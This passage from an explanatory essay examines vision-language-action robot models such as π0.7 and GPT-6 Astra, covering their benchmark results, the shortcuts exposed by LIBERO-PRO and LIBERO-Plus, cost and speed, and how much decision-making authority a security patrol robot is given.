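One could also object that narrow AI is going out of date. Since about 2023, engineers have been building vision-language-action models, which control a robot's movements directly. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion adjustable numbers and works as follows:

1. The model receives recent pictures from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
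2. A second model breaks this down into the next small task, such as "open the fridge door". Another can draw a picture of how the scene should look once the robot has done it.
3. A large network, originally trained on pictures and text, combines all this into lists of numbers that describe the scene and the task.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses these to generate a short sequence of movements. It starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement.
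5. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

Starting from random numbers lets the model produce one of several good movements rather than an average of them. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock the cup over.

During training, the model learns to make recorded movements as probable as possible:

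$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

*θ* stands for the adjustable numbers, *o* for the recent pictures and joint positions, *C* for the instruction and other context, and *a* for the next *H* movements. The action expert maximises an approximation of this. The context includes a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes, so the model can learn even from failed attempts. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for a movement of quality 5 without mistakes.

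Physical Intelligence claims that the model follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It also reports that a robot never trained to fold laundry could fold a T-shirt as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling the robot. An earlier model, described in *π0.5* (2025), worked in three real homes it had not encountered before. The company ran these tests itself, mostly on household chores. The same approach could generate wheel movements for a patrol robot, but the home tests don't show whether it would work in a station, where there are more strangers.

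A model with broad initial training can lose general abilities when it is later trained for a specific task. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested π0, the first model in this series, on questions about pictures and text. The model almost never gave the exact right answer, and it tended to repeat the fragment "increa". Training it to move a robot had apparently destroyed its ability to produce language. A security company that adapts a foundation model to driving should check that the adapted model can still describe what it films.

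### The salad dressing that wasn't there

Early tests made these models look more capable than they were. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm on a table, such as putting salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different positions.

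In one experiment, a robot arm still reached for the place where the salad dressing usually stood after the bottle had been removed. When the instruction was replaced with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement. Models that scored above 90% on the ordinary test fell to almost zero when objects were moved further or the task changed slightly. The best model, π0.5, still completed 38% of tasks in one group after the objects had been moved, while two other models completed none. Like the intruder detector that learned to recognise lamps, these models had learned a shortcut.

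Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time. The table shows the share of tasks completed by π0 and by OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available model:

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Position of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |
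| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Starting position of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% |

New lighting did little harm, but a new camera angle could ruin a model's performance. Mounting the same camera higher on next year's robot would be such a change. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the arm's wrist, and a version without that camera completed only 16.8% of tasks after a change of viewpoint. New wording caused only a small loss, but in one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all, so it probably wasn't using the words.

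Newer models are much more robust. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists OpenVLA-OFT at 71.4% over all seven changes and π0.5 at 84.6%. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% for a model fine-tuned only on the standard demonstrations. That model completed 96.2% of tasks after a change in the arm's starting position, the change that had reduced π0 to 6.6%. But *ΔWAM* also acknowledges that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects, both of which are common in a station concourse.

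### GPT-6 Astra leaves the simulator

The newest results come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was not built for robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 sets of simulated robot tasks. Before each task, the model could study the training demonstrations and write itself notes and small programs, but it was not retrained. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. With these advantages, it completed more than 95% of tasks on the LIBERO tests in the study, including LIBERO-PRO, where earlier models' scores had collapsed a year before.

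It did almost as well at navigation, reaching the goal in around 90% of simulated tasks with spoken-style route descriptions to follow. On a set of longer, multi-stage journeys, its success rate was the lowest of all 12, and extra steps hardly helped. When it could not reach an intermediate destination, it sometimes lost track of its plan and wandered.

On real robots the model had no demonstrations, and the researchers limited its time instead of its steps.

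| Real task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Turning, approaching and stopping with a humanoid robot | 3 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

Of these tasks, navigating and searching is the closest to a patrol, and the robot succeeded at it in 39% of 23 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 59%. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, and the model had no demonstrations and could not take unlimited time, so the fall from 90% in simulation does not measure the effect of reality alone. A fair comparison would use the same route, instructions and time limit in a building and in its simulated copy. The learned crowd planner that did much worse among recorded pedestrians is another reason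 not to trust a simulated score.

The model is also very slow. On the humanoid robot, it spent about 90% of each run computing what to do, and a single attempt to move an object took over an hour. A simulator can pause during this computation, but in a station passengers would keep moving around the robot before it could act.

The cost is less of a problem. On one of the LIBERO tests, each task took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, the small units of text and image data that such models process. The paper's rule of thumb is $1 per million tokens, so the model cost about $1 an hour, compared with $9 an hour for New York's subway robot. On harder tasks, a single attempt could cost $19. Even at $1 an hour, the client would get only about one small chore done each hour.

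Engineers can combine a slow general model with a fast narrow one. On another set of simulated tasks, a version of π0.5 trained for those tasks succeeded in 6.9% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 15.6%. When π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them four at a time before the arm carried them out, success rose to 25.8%, at little extra cost over GPT-6 Astra alone. Adding demonstrations raised success to 54.2% but used about seven times as many tokens. A patrol robot could similarly keep its ordinary local planner for driving and use a general model when an alert needs a second look.

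GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot that had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the stem could not film the vase's mouth. The model moved the other arm until its camera had a view of the opening, then completed the task. This ability would be especially useful on patrol, where a robot could look behind a pillar for the owner of a suitcase without waiting for an operator to tell it where to drive.

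### Will it change soon?

Cummings's forecast has no date, which makes it harder to check than her earlier one. In 2014 she wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now" and that progress was slow. To illustrate the state of computer vision, she cited software that had learned from unlabelled pictures and sorted objects into some 20,000 categories with only 15.8% accuracy, reportedly 70% better than the previous best. By 2025, the best image models matched or beat the best human volunteer on most of the strange pictures in *LAION-C*.

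She was therefore too cautious about vision, but her caution about acting under uncertainty still seems largely justified. Recent progress on simulated tasks has been fast, and the best driving software more than halved its gap to the best human score in the Earth Rover Challenge between 2024 and 2025. Yet the pavement robots still needed help every 116 metres, and GPT-6 Astra could not keep up with moving surroundings. Faster computers may solve Astra's problem before training in more locations solves that of the pavement robots.

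Better models will not remove all of the difficulty, because an image of a man beside a ticket machine does not show what he intends to do. A better model might combine the image with other evidence, such as footage from the previous week or the man's answer to a question, if the law and the client allow it.

### Describing is not deciding

Better scene description also leaves open what the robot may do about the scene. Cummings's 2014 article reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that ranks systems by who makes the decision. Four of its levels fit security work particularly well:

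| Level | Who decides | Possible use on a patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The computer suggests one action | The robot recommends sending a guard |
| 5 | It acts if a person approves | It plays a warning after the operator agrees |
| 6 | It acts unless a person vetoes this in time | It calls a guard unless the operator cancels within 30 seconds |
| 7 | It acts, then informs a person | It tells a smoker about the ban and logs the reminder |

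A more accurate model makes a level 4 robot's suggestions more useful, but the robot stays at level 4 until somebody gives it more authority. How much authority it gets is up to the client and the law, and should depend on the harm a mistake would cause. A park can safely let software remind people not to smoke without human approval, because a false alarm only annoys someone who wasn't smoking.

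The robot must also be physically able to carry out the response it selects. Even with a perfect description of a fight, neither a K5 nor its remote operator could separate two people. A humanoid robot might one day be strong enough, but before a client let it restrain anyone, somebody would have to authorize it to use force and accept responsibility when it grabbed the wrong person.
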